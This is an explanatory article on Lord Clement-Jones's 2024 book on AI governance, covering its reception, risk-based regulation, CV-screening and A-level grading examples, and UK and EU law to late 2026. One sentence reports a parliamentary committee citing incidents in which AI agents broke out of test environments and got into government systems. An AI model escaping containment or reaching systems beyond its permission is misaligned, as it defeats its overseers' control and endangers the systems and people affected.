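# Lord Clement-Jones's "Living with the Algorithm: Servant or Master?" (2024): its case for regulating AI and how it was received

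## The book, its author and its reception

*Living with the Algorithm: Servant or Master? AI Governance and Policy for the Future* is a 160-page book on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Its author, Tim Clement-Jones, sits for the Liberal Democrats in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the British Parliament. Unicorn published the paperback in the United Kingdom on 28 March 2024 at £14.99, the e-book on 20 May, and the paperback in North America on 18 July. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows to turn an input into a result. Clement-Jones worries about algorithms ranging from software that sifts job applicants to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. He wants governments to regulate AI according to the risk of each use, argues that such rules sustain public trust, and calls on countries to make their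 standards compatible.

Sellers credit *Living with the Algorithm* (2024) differently. A library supplier lists Clement-Jones as the author, "assisted by Coran Darling", while a bookseller lists the two as joint authors. Darling works in the AI and data team at DLA Piper, a global law firm, where he helps companies deal with new rules on technology. It is unclear which passages he drafted, but the opening chapter, at least, is written as if by one person, describing what "the author believes".

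### Clement-Jones's work on AI

The book followed eight years of parliamentary work on AI. In 2016 Clement-Jones helped to found the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal cross-party group with no power over legislation, according to the list of his posts in Queen Mary University of London's *Book Celebration* (2024). In 2017 and 2018 he chaired the House of Lords Select Committee on AI, a group of peers appointed to take evidence and report on the subject. It published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in 2018, and a follow-up appeared in 2020. He then pressed for a Lords inquiry into AI in weapons systems and sat on the committee that carried it out. That committee reported in December 2023, three months before the book came out, which probably explains why a short book on regulation has a section on autonomous weapons.

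Two international posts explain his attention to other countries' rules. At the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, he was a consultant to the committee that studied what an AI treaty might contain. He was also a founding member of the parliamentary group on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that coordinates economic policy.

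Clement-Jones is also paid to advise the law firm DLA Piper, where he was once London managing partner, on AI policy and regulation. He declared this interest at the start of a Lords speech in January 2026 (Clement-Jones, 2026, *Superintelligent AI*). It is hard to say which way it would push him, because law firms earn fees when companies need help with new rules, but those companies often want the rules kept light.

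Clement-Jones wrote the book as an opposition politician. A peer outside government can try to amend ministers' bills or introduce a private member's bill (a bill from a member of either House who is not a minister), but few private members' bills become law without government support. Publishing is another way to argue for regulation, and he had been making parts of the argument for a while. In his 2022 article *Creating the best framework for AI in the UK*, he had already asked people to be clear about the purpose of new technologies, and he repeats the request in the book's first chapter.

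### The ten chapters

Chapter 1, listed on the e-book site Perlego as "The AI Narrative", is about the stories people tell about AI. Clement-Jones likens following AI news to watching *Soap*, a 1970s American television comedy that promised each week to end viewers' confusion and then added to it. One of his examples is a headline about killer robots that followed his own committee's 2018 report. He also compares the 2023 open letters, in which several thousand technologists asked for a temporary halt to AI development and over a thousand others predicted that AI would be a force for good if people made the right decisions. He wrongly writes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google after signing a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton had announced his departure at the start of May 2023, about four weeks before the statement appeared.

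Clement-Jones calls himself a "cautious optimist" and says that any use of AI must produce some "societal (or organisational) good". The words in brackets make this test easy to pass, since almost any cost saving is good for the organisation that makes it. In the next sentence he sets a much stricter test, requiring individual or societal benefit and ruling out automation "as an end in itself". A company that replaced its call centre with a chatbot only to save money would probably fail this stricter test, though it would pass the first.

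The book draws on Greek myth, which is a little unexpected in a work on policy. Jason Sinclair (2024) noted in *Living with the Algorithm*, an article for the accountants' institute ICAEW, that Midas, Talos (a bronze giant) and Sisyphus all appear. Clement-Jones told him in an interview that the Greeks always believed in something beyond them that could threaten them.

Chapter 2 discusses how governments identify AI risks and plan for them, according to Darren Grayson Chng's *Book Review* (2025), a chapter-by-chapter account for the Society for Computers and Law. Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, so a film recommender faces lighter duties than software that screens patients. An impact assessment is a structured study, made before anyone uses a system, of whom it could harm and how to prevent that.

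Chapter 3 covers democracy and freedom of speech. The subject was timely because 2024 was a landmark year for elections around the world, as Airmic, the risk managers' association, pointed out in *Living with the algorithm* (2024). According to Chng, Clement-Jones describes how AI has contributed to disinformation (false material spread on purpose) and how various countries are trying to protect democratic values from it. In her Law Gazette review, *Living with the Algorithm*, the freelance journalist Joanna Goodman also drew attention to less obvious threats from face recognition that tracks people's movements and behavioural advertising that nudges them into choices they might not otherwise have made.

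Disinformation and nudges call for different remedies. An official can try to show that a faked video of a candidate is false. A nudge may contain no false statement, so a rule against disinformation would not cover it, and the remedy would have to address how companies collect and use personal data. A law that removes false claims also raises a free speech problem, because it gives somebody the power to decide which claims are false. Neither reviewer reports how Clement-Jones would resolve this.

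In chapter 4, Lord Clement-Jones examines AI in public services, policing and weapons. This includes automated decision-making, where software makes or largely determines a decision about a person.

Chapter 5 is titled "AI and IP Rewarding Human Creativity", which suggests that Clement-Jones sympathises with human creators. Intellectual property (IP) includes copyright, patents and other rights that let creators control their work and charge for it. Generative AI has opened two disputes over IP. The first is about training. Developers train their models on enormous quantities of writing, pictures and music, much of it in copyright, and creators want a say in this use and payment for it. The second is about who, if anyone, owns the text and images that the models produce, which is often uncertain. Chng enjoyed this chapter, which he summarised as an account of how AI challenges traditional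 ideas of rights and ownership.

Announcing the book for ACID, which campaigns against the copying of designs, Dids Macdonald complained that language models were "driving a bullet train through intellectual property as we know it". Clement-Jones is an ambassador for ACID, and in 2025 he became chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects payments for writers. So he stands with the rights holders in the dispute over AI and intellectual property. An AI developer would reply that a model learns from works and does not, in general, reproduce them. That is the argument Clement-Jones would most need to answer, but no reviewer mentions his response to it.

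In chapter 6, on skills and work, Clement-Jones discusses training, digital literacy, digital exclusion (being unable to get online or to cope once there) and data poverty (being unable to afford enough internet data). In a passage that Sinclair quotes, he also worries about the "potential hollowing out of professional skills". Junior lawyers and accountants learn by doing the laborious middle steps of a job under senior supervision. If AI takes over those steps, the firm still gets its document, but the junior does not learn to judge whether it is any good.

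He put this more clearly in conversation than on the page. He gave Sinclair the example of a company takeover, where AI now analyses the data and the young associate "doesn't quite get that leg up". In the book he asks how "young professionals and other experts" will gain experience "in mid-career", which treats two groups with different problems as one. A trainee may never acquire the skill, while someone fifteen years into a career may lose it through lack of use.

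Sinclair compared this worry with the AI Jobs Barometer, an analysis of over half a billion job advertisements from 15 countries that the accountancy firm PwC published in May 2024. Jobs were growing 27% more slowly in occupations with high exposure to AI, while specialist AI jobs carried a wage premium of up to 25%. These figures measure hiring and pay, so they provide little evidence about whether juniors are still learning anything.

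Later writing comes closer. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* argues that AI does well at administrative tasks such as filing and data entry but struggles with judgment, so experience helps protect workers from replacement. Entry-level workers who never gain that experience lack this protection. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, likewise see more pressure on knowledge work at a computer than on craftspeople's manual skills, and they observe that novices can now produce expert-level work with AI's help. This makes trainees' lack of experience harder to notice. An employer whose trainees turn in expert-looking work has little immediate reason to spend money on training them, and may discover the gaps in their knowledge only when the AI makes a mistake that nobody in the office can spot.

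The regulatory argument takes up most of the remaining chapters. Chapter 7 runs from ethical principles to legal liability and the duties of company boards. In chapter 8, "The Role of Regulation: Patchwork Quilt or Fishing Net?", Clement-Jones compares the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. The comparison needs some vocabulary:

- Horizontal regulation is one set of rules that applies across all sectors of the economy, where the alternative is separate rules for medicine, banking and so on.
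- Binding rules are duties that the law sets and a regulator or court can enforce. Voluntary principles lack that force.
- A technical standard is an agreed written specification, for instance of how to test or manage an AI system. A standards body issues it, and it stays voluntary unless a law requires it.
- Standards are interoperable when meeting one country's or body's standard counts, wholly or partly, towards meeting another's.

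Chapter 9 deals with international competition and relations with China. In the tenth and last he goes back over his themes.

### Reviews and events

Three people reviewed the book at some length, and all three liked it. Goodman gave it four stars out of five in the Law Gazette, the trade paper for solicitors in England and Wales. Writing in late 2024, she thought the book had become more relevant since publication because the EU's AI Act had come into force and Britain had elected a Labour government. She recommended it to innovators and policymakers, but warned that it is "not an easy read", which she attributed to the topic, and noted its academic style and 42 pages of references. She mistakenly blamed Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, for the failed attempt to predict A-level grades during the pandemic, when the body responsible was Ofqual, the exams regulator.

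Chng, a data and technology lawyer in Singapore, calls the book "a jewel for policymakers and regulators" and a good introduction for everyone else. But he wanted much more of it, with deeper treatment of intellectual property, geopolitical tensions and how to mitigate AI risks. Thin coverage of mitigation is a serious weakness in a book that asks governments to regulate by risk. Chng was a friendly reader who sought out the book after hearing Clement-Jones speak at a webinar in July 2024. He also puts AI regulations into practice for a living, so his view of what is missing deserves some weight.

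Goodman found the book heavy and Chng found it slight, and both complaints make sense given how its pages are divided. References take up 42 of the 160 pages, which leaves fewer than 120 for ten chapters, or under twelve pages each. One chapter covers weapons, live facial recognition and the whole of government. Clement-Jones seems to recognise how brief this coverage is, as he told readers, in words that Sinclair quotes, that he had "only scratched the surface".

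Sinclair's July 2024 piece is part review and part interview. He called the book "sober, but non-apocalyptic" and offered no criticism beyond the author's own. He told readers that Clement-Jones had sat on the board of ICAEW's Corporate Finance Faculty until 2023. The article is more useful for its quotations from the book and its author than as an assessment of either.

Much of the other attention came from people and organisations with ties to Clement-Jones. Airmic's notice calls him "a good friend" of the association and mentions the roundtables he had hosted for it at the House of Lords. ACID was announcing a book by its own ambassador. Queen Mary University of London held a celebration of the book on 5 December 2024, when Clement-Jones chaired its governing council. Two of the three listed speakers were professors there, who were unlikely to criticise the book harshly at such an event.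 Homebrewed Christianity's podcast notice, *Tim Clement-Jones* (2024), praises a "very clear-sighted explanation" of why and how to regulate AI, but the presenter was introducing a guest. The praise may well be sincere, but the only independent verdicts are Goodman's and Chng's, both of them short and written for lawyers.

No review of the book in an academic journal has come to light, nor any research paper that cites it. This may be partly because it is a short book for general readers in a field where laws change quickly; the AI Act came into force within five months of the book's publication. There seem to be no hostile reviews either, but that is weak evidence that its argument is strong, since opponents of AI regulation had little need to answer a book from a small publisher.

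The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank that usually argues against regulation, invited Clement-Jones to its book club on 23 May 2024, with the Conservative peer Lord Kamall as chair. He might have met some opposition there, but the institute's notice is polite and neutral and includes no account of what the audience said to him.

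## Rules scaled to risk, and the claim that they build trust

Clement-Jones argues in the book that regulation can help innovation by building trust in AI. AI poses risks to people's rights and safety, he writes, and the public will stop trusting it if those risks are ignored. People who distrust AI will not use it, so its innovators lose as well. Good rules help innovation by preventing some of the harm and giving people a reason to trust what they are offered. He concludes cautiously that regulation is "not necessarily the enemy of innovation". A single helpful rule would be enough to prove that, so a government can't use it to decide which rules to make.

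In a speech in May 2025, he added a reason that has less to do with the public. He said that many potential adopters hesitate because they are unsure about liability, ethical limits and public acceptance, according to extracts published by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Clear rules on liability could persuade a hospital to buy diagnostic software even if its patients had never heard of the rules. He also said there was "good evidence" that regulation can stimulate innovation, but the extracts include only his reasons for thinking so, not any studies.

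The trust argument works best where people can refuse to use the technology, as someone who distrusts a chatbot can. A job applicant usually can't stop an employer from running a CV through screening software, and may not know it happened, so the employer can adopt the software even if applicants don't trust it. The case for regulating such software therefore has to rest mainly on applicants' rights, whether or not the rules help innovation.

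Accounts of the book's attitude to innovation appear to conflict. In the description given by the bookseller Bateman Books, the publisher promises "innovation-friendly approaches to regulation". But Chng reports that Clement-Jones warns against this focus because it can mislead regulators and hinder effective governance. Clement-Jones wants regulators to assess and calibrate risk instead, and to put guardrails around high-impact outcomes.

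Both descriptions can be right if he expects good rules to lead to innovation but doesn't want regulators to make it their goal. A regulator trying to be innovation-friendly asks whether a rule might put developers off, instead of who could get hurt and how badly. Regulators who measure risk will leave most harmless software alone anyway. The warning was probably also a criticism of British ministers, whose 2023 white paper (a statement of planned policy) was called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

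### How much law he asks for

The book opens with a line from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, "We should regulate AI before it regulates us". According to Chng and Goodman, it proposes a governance framework that encourages transparency and trust. Such a framework could consist of binding rules, voluntary principles or both, and neither reviewer describes a particular law that Clement-Jones wants Parliament to pass.

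Clement-Jones's speeches are much plainer. In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, a Lords debate of July 2023, he called for risk-based regulation across all sectors and specific rules in sectors such as financial services. Common standards for testing, impact assessment, audit and monitoring would support both. He dismissed the white paper as "toothless exhortation". He repeated this proposal in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill Debate* on 22 March 2024, six days before the book came out, crediting it to a House of Commons committee and saying that it should bind both developers and adopters. He ended by asking "why are we not legislating?"

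In his 2022 article, Clement-Jones had already called the case for risk-based horizontal regulation "irrefutable". He probably meant the book to ask for at least as much, but his speeches are firmer evidence that he wants a statute.

### One CV-screening tool under three sets of rules

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a retailer, which buys software that scores each CV by how closely it resembles those of past successful staff. Gaps in employment lower the score. More of the women have gaps, often because they were looking after children, so the software passes 200 men and only 120 women to a manager. The rules have to ensure that someone notices women are getting through at 60% of the men's rate, and that someone can make the retailer or the developer act.

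The British government's 2023 white paper set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply them, each in its own sector, but did not put the principles into statute or give the regulators new powers. Fairness, transparency and contestability are all relevant to the retailer's software, but it is hard to say who would apply them. The Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers equality law. Clement-Jones pointed out in March 2024 that no effective regulator covers the workplace.

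Older laws protect the applicants better than the principles do. A rejected woman could claim indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, and the retailer would then have to justify its scoring. Data protection law would probably require the retailer to carry out an impact assessment, and gives people extra safeguards when software alone makes a significant decision about them. Clement-Jones accepted in 2023 that these laws deal with some of the problems, but said that nothing obliged anyone to design AI for transparency, explainability and accountability. That is a little too strong, because data protection law already requires transparency and accountability from anyone who handles personal data.

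His practical complaint still holds, though. The woman receives a rejection email but does not see the 200 and the 120, so she has no particular reason to go to a tribunal. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes made this point in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), saying that young people miss shortlists without knowing that AI removed them, and would have little redress if they did know.

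Another question is who should answer for the fault. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, concludes that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. The applicant would sue the retailer, even though the retailer may have no way of seeing how the software treats a career gap.

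**The European approach.** The EU's AI Act is horizontal regulation that sorts AI by use. Recruitment happens to supply an example for every tier:

- The Act bans software that infers candidates' emotions from their faces or voices in a job interview, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety purposes.
- Software that filters or ranks job applications counts as high-risk, and most of the Act's detailed duties apply to this tier.
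- A chatbot that answers applicants' questions has to make clear that they are dealing with a machine.
- A spam filter on the recruiter's inbox attracts almost no duties.

The retailer's tool is therefore high-risk. Its developer would have to examine the training data for bias, manage known risks, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The retailer would have to tell applicants about the software and assign competent people to oversee it. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision.

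Under these rules, the developer should check for the gap between men and women before the software receives any real CVs. The check falls to the developer because the Act does not require outside approval for recruitment software. The Act also does not define how large a gap is too large, which would still depend on equality law.

Sorting AI systems by use is harder when a product has no fixed use. A shop manager might paste fifty CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. The retailer would then probably take on the developer's duties under the Act, because it used a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, and very few shop managers will know that. The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models would not require the manager to check the five names.

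Clement-Jones's formula resembles the European one, with sector rules added. A cross-sector law would place duties on both developer and retailer, including risk assessment, audit and monitoring, and would give the applicant a route to redress. If the employer were a bank, the financial regulator could add further requirements. Monitoring is useful because a hiring tool that treated men and women alike in testing may stop doing so when a different group of people applies. The formula leaves open who would pay for the audits and whether a corner shop would have the same duties as a supermarket chain.

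### Would laws make people trust AI?

The best figures come from a survey of 3,513 UK residents, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). In the survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute. The sampling was good. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the fieldwork took place in November 2024 and used a probability-based panel, which researchers recruit at random instead of relying on volunteers.

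Other safeguards were nearly as popular. UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reports that 65% would be more comfortable with procedures for appealing decisions, and 61% with more information about how AI had contributed to a decision. The rejected job applicant would want both. But the closeness of the three figures is a reason for caution, because few people will tell an interviewer that a safeguard wouldn't make them more comfortable. The question did not mention costs, and respondents could imagine whatever law they liked.

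Poll results also depend on wording. In ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), 56% thought policymakers should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. A sensible person could agree with both this statement and the Ada Lovelace Institute's. ITIF is an American technology think tank that tends to be wary of regulation, while the Ada Lovelace Institute campaigns for more of it.

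Clement-Jones has used polling rather freely. In the June 2026 debate he cited two Ada Lovelace Institute findings: 89% of the public want an independent regulator that can enforce rules on AI, and 48% oppose loosening those rules to help Britain keep up with other countries. The second figure, on the trade-off that ministers worry about most, falls short of a majority. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript from July, a peer who advises DLA Piper on AI, evidently Clement-Jones, says that nine in ten of the British public "clearly want" mandatory standards. If he is relying on the 89% figure, he has treated support for a regulator as support for mandatory standards, which is slightly different.

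None of these surveys measures whether people use AI more once a law exists. People's behaviour suggests that trust matters less than Clement-Jones thinks. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October 2026, found that half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust. A month earlier, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry about AI was growing. Britain had no general AI law at the time, and less than four years had passed since the launch of ChatGPT began the boom in chatbots. So the strong form of the claim, that people will not adopt AI without trust, is wrong for everyday uses.

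A weaker form of the claim may still hold. In an Ipsos poll for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 38% named lack of trust as a barrier to adoption. The research programme RAi UK, which looked at where people limit or reject AI tools, reported growing caution from a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults in June 2026. Someone might ask a chatbot for a recipe but refuse to let one influence a medical decision. Rules could reduce that reluctance if it comes from feeling unprotected, but if people are reluctant because they have seen the software make mistakes, a law will help only by making the software better.

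The argument nonetheless has supporters outside Clement-Jones's party. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority, argues in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. The committee thinks that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust.

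### The case against new law

British ministers mostly defend the existing regulators. In the June 2026 debate, Baroness Lloyd said for the government that AI has so many applications that most of it is best regulated at the point of use, by regulators who understand their own sectors. She said consistency is not always the most important principle. When Lord Holmes asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, she defended regulation that fits its context, which does not help a job applicant in a field without one.

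Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, objected in the same debate that red tape favours large companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". Scaling rules to risk does not fully answer this objection. A three-person start-up that sells CV-screening software is in the high-risk tier because of what the software does, so it would need much of the same paperwork as a large company.

JD Vance, the US Vice President, made a more sweeping objection in February 2025. The future of AI, he said in a speech that Hogg (2025), in *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*, quotes, "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building. Clement-Jones rejects the choice between the two. CXOTalk's *House of Lords Members on AI*, which summarises an interview with him and Holmes, attributes to both the view that it is a "false choice", since proportionate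 rules build the confidence that leads people to adopt AI. (The blunter phrase "complete nonsense" is Holmes's.)

This is a fair answer to Vance, who assumes that safety and building conflict without showing that they do. Each proposed rule still has to be judged on its costs. Clement-Jones told CXOTalk that rules do not work without "serious fines", and pointed to EU digital competition law, under which fines can reach 10% of a company's global turnover. Fines that large might reassure the public, but they would also frighten the hesitant businesses he hopes to encourage, unless the rules were very clear.

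The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, on 6 December 2026 because Britain might lose access to them. This worry is narrower and harder to dismiss. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials fear that if Britain creates a new regulator, the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, could lose its early access to American models, which the companies grant voluntarily.

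Lord Black of Brentwood had offered some evidence against this kind of fear in June. Google had just announced that it would give publishers more control over the use of their work around the world, after the British competition authority moved to impose binding requirements on its search business. Black concluded that big technology companies will not flee proportionate regulation. But Google has a large and profitable search business in Britain, and a developer deciding where to release a new model may have less to lose by leaving Britain out. Reynolds's worry is in any case about frontier models, so it does not justify exempting a retailer from checking its CV software.

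### Where the law stands in December 2026

Britain has no general AI Act. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Parker, *Great public expectations*, 2025). In July 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, was still promising a consultation on legislation, but said that it would be wrong to rush (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The promise was absent from the King's Speech of May 2026, which lists the government's planned bills.

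Clement-Jones told the Lords that ministers had abandoned their manifesto promise "without explanation", and asked why they did not bring forward a cross-sector framework. The complaint is reasonable, but the manifesto had promised only a law on a handful of frontier developers, which would not have covered most CV-screening software.

Ministers chose to work through the regulators. In January 2026 they asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI, and they have since announced a bill to let businesses test new products in "sandboxes", where a regulator relaxes some rules under supervision. Clement-Jones likes sandboxes in principle, but he objects to the bill because a successful trial could lead ministers to permanently set aside the relevant law.

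Lord Holmes has introduced a private member's bill that would create an AI Authority to look for gaps between regulators. It would also provide for AI responsible officers in businesses and labels on AI-generated material. Clement-Jones, who has a narrower bill of his own on algorithms in public authorities, called it "a really good start". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* records that Holmes's bill reached third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, shortly before the general election stopped it. Holmes reintroduced the same text on 4 March 2025, but it had only its formal first reading before the session ended. In February 2026 he was still asking parliamentarians for a cross-sector law, in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026).

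The strongest official support for Clement-Jones's position came on 14 September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The bill would sort AI by level of risk, ban some uses outright and require prior approval for others that carry a high risk to human rights. The committee also wants duties for everyone from designer to user, and a single independent regulator with power to punish. Prior approval would go further than the EU does for recruitment software. The committee warned that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. That would matter to a retailer whose manager approves every shortlist without reading the rejected CVs.

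The government had two months to reply, but the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, complains that the deadline of 14 November passed without a response. In a September letter to the chair of the Commons business committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But the measures he announced in October in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) were about cyber defence and responding to serious incidents, and in November the Prime Minister indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

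The EU has the law that Britain lacks, but it has postponed much of it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Recruitment software and other listed uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a retailer in Berlin can use AI to screen CVs without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, much as one in Birmingham can. The delay also postpones the best available test of the trust argument, which is whether Europeans take up high-risk AI faster or more slowly once the rules apply.

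## Algorithms in public services, policing, weapons and companies

Clement-Jones gives the state's use of AI its own chapter. According to Chng, his main argument there is that a system covering a whole population can do immense harm through discrimination, breaches of privacy and reduced access to justice, even when officials don't rely solely on software. Someone whose council wrongly suspects them of benefit fraud also can't switch to another council, whereas a job applicant rejected by one retailer's software can apply to another retailer.

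An algorithm can still cause harm when a human signs off each decision. Suppose fraud is equally common in two neighbourhoods, but a council's software flags 8% of benefit claimants in one and 2% in the other. Even if officials checked every flagged file carefully and cleared everyone who was innocent, people in the first neighbourhood would be investigated four times as often. The officials might never notice, because the pattern does not appear in any single file. The software would also have read the personal data of everyone it did not flag.

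Clement-Jones gave examples in a Lords debate in December 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2024). Citing the privacy campaigners Big Brother Watch, he said that councils had secretly given 540,000 benefit applicants fraud-risk scores, and that a flawed algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants. Until 2021 Durham Police used a tool that predicted reoffending partly from a person's postcode. The tool only informed charging decisions, so it illustrates his worry about software that advises as well as software that decides.

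### Facial recognition and weapons

With live facial recognition, a police camera films a crowd, software compares each face with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone who matches. If the software wrongly matched one passer-by in 10,000, filming 100,000 people would produce about ten false alerts. A careful officer could dismiss most of them, but this would not protect the privacy of everyone else whose face was scanned.

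The book has a section on facial recognition, though its reviewers do not say what rule it proposes. In February 2020 Clement-Jones had introduced a bill to suspend the technology's use in public places during a review. That August the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. In December 2025 the Home Office, which had already paid for more camera vans, opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

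The question of human sign-off is most serious for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. An operator with ten seconds to approve a target may do so without properly assessing it, and nobody can appeal afterwards. In December 2023, the Lords committee that Clement-Jones had pressed for recommended that the government define these weapons, keep them under human control throughout their life, and ban AI from nuclear command. The committee's report is the best guide to his views on the subject, although the other members also had to agree to it.

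Armed forces can fairly object to requiring human approval for every shot, because a ship's gun that defends against incoming missiles may have to fire before a sailor could react. In such cases, human control has to mean deciding in advance where, when and against what the gun may fire. General AI laws are unlikely to settle this, because the EU's AI Act excludes military uses and Clement-Jones's later bill exempts national security.

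### Using contracts to secure quality

The book also suggests that governments can use procurement rules and contract clauses to ensure the quality of AI systems. Chng, a former government employee, found this short discussion interesting. A council buying fraud-scoring software, for example, would not need a new Act to require the supplier to disclose error rates for different groups, allow independent tests and give notice before changing the model.

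Peers in the December 2024 debate explained why this is difficult. Baroness Hamwee said that buyers struggle to challenge suppliers' untested claims, and that suppliers often cite commercial confidentiality. Baroness Lane-Fox recalled that procurement was the Government Digital Service's fifth priority when it started in 2010, and that the service never got to it. Lord Tarassenko pointed out that American companies update and withdraw their large models when they choose, so a department may be unable to reproduce last year's decision from the same data.

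A benefit claimant is not a party to the council's contract with its software supplier either. If the supplier breaks its promise about error rates, the council can complain, but it may not want to if the software is saving it money.

### The A-level grades of 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had advised holding them with social distancing. Ministers instead told it to standardise teachers' estimates and avoid excessive grade inflation. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method:

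1. Teachers estimated a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students.
2. The model predicted the spread of grades at each school from its past results in the subject, adjusting for any change in students' earlier attainment.
3. Students received those grades in rank order.
4. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades. For groups of roughly 5 to 15, the model mixed teachers' grades with the statistical prediction.

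For example, a school might have 20 students in a subject and past results of 10% As, 30% Bs, 40% Cs and 20% Ds. If this year's group had done about as well in earlier exams as previous groups, the model would award two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teacher had estimated five As, the students ranked third, fourth and fifth would get Bs. The student ranked first could not get an A*, however good she was, because the school's past results included none. In a class of four, she would have got the grade her teacher estimated.

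Across England, the model lowered about 281,000 of 718,276 A-level grades (39.1%), raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. About 25,000 results fell by two or more grades.

Ofqual had good reason to adjust the teachers' estimates. Awarding them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and would have rewarded students whose teachers were generous. But the model was much better at producing a plausible national total than at grading one person. In tests on 2019 data, Ofqual counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within one grade either way, even though a university place can depend on one grade. By that measure, predictions were accurate for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects.

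The exception for small classes created a second unfairness. The share of Latin results at grade A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics. Private schools particularly benefited because they have more small classes.

Students got their results on 13 August, and four days later the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor (2020), told MPs that the approach had failed to win public confidence even where it worked exactly as intended. Students would not accept a lower grade based on rankings and predictions when they had never sat the exam. He thought a better algorithm would have made little difference.

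Clement-Jones told the Lords that the algorithm had unfairly cost students university places, "particularly those from lower-income areas". Ofqual disputes that students from poorer areas were particularly affected. Its analyses found that the gap between richer and poorer students had not widened, and *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), which announces its later research, says that students from poorer families were treated fairly. But individual students could still lose badly without the average gap widening. Taylor himself said that about 0.2% of grades were affected by a problem with bright students at historically low-attaining schools, whom Ofqual had left to rely on appeals.

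Goodman uses the affair as an example of the explainability problem, but it is not a very good one. Ofqual published more than 300 pages on the model on results day, and the explanation was simple enough for students to see what was wrong with the model.

### His bill on public authorities

Clement-Jones had been trying for some years to legislate on public authorities' use of algorithms. His *Public Authority Algorithm Bill* of 2021 would have required impact assessments and created a minister for standards in algorithm use. In March 2024, the month the book came out, the legal charities JUSTICE and Public Law Project (2024) backed his amendments on algorithm use to a data protection bill. The bill lapsed at that year's general election.

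He introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill on 9 September 2024. It covers software that advises officials as well as software that replaces them. Under UK Parliament's text of the bill, a public authority would have to:

- complete an impact assessment before deployment, including a bias test and independent scrutiny of the system's accuracy;
- publish a record of how the system works and how officials use it;
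- list its use on a public register and give affected people a personalised explanation;
- train staff, and give those making the final decision the authority to challenge the software;
- normally keep logs for five years, showing whether officials followed the software's recommendations;
- refuse any system that contracts, technical barriers or intellectual property prevent it from assessing properly.

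Ministers would also have to provide an independent service for settling disputes. The logs are a particularly good idea, because an office that accepts every one of 10,000 recommendations is probably not reviewing them. But the bill sets no fines and names no regulator to enforce these duties.

Some of the duties would have done little in 2020. Ofqual did test its model for bias, and the model passed. A student given a personalised explanation would have learned that she had lost her A because of other people's results, which was what made students angry. A dispute service would have faced up to 281,000 complaints in the few days when universities were filling places.

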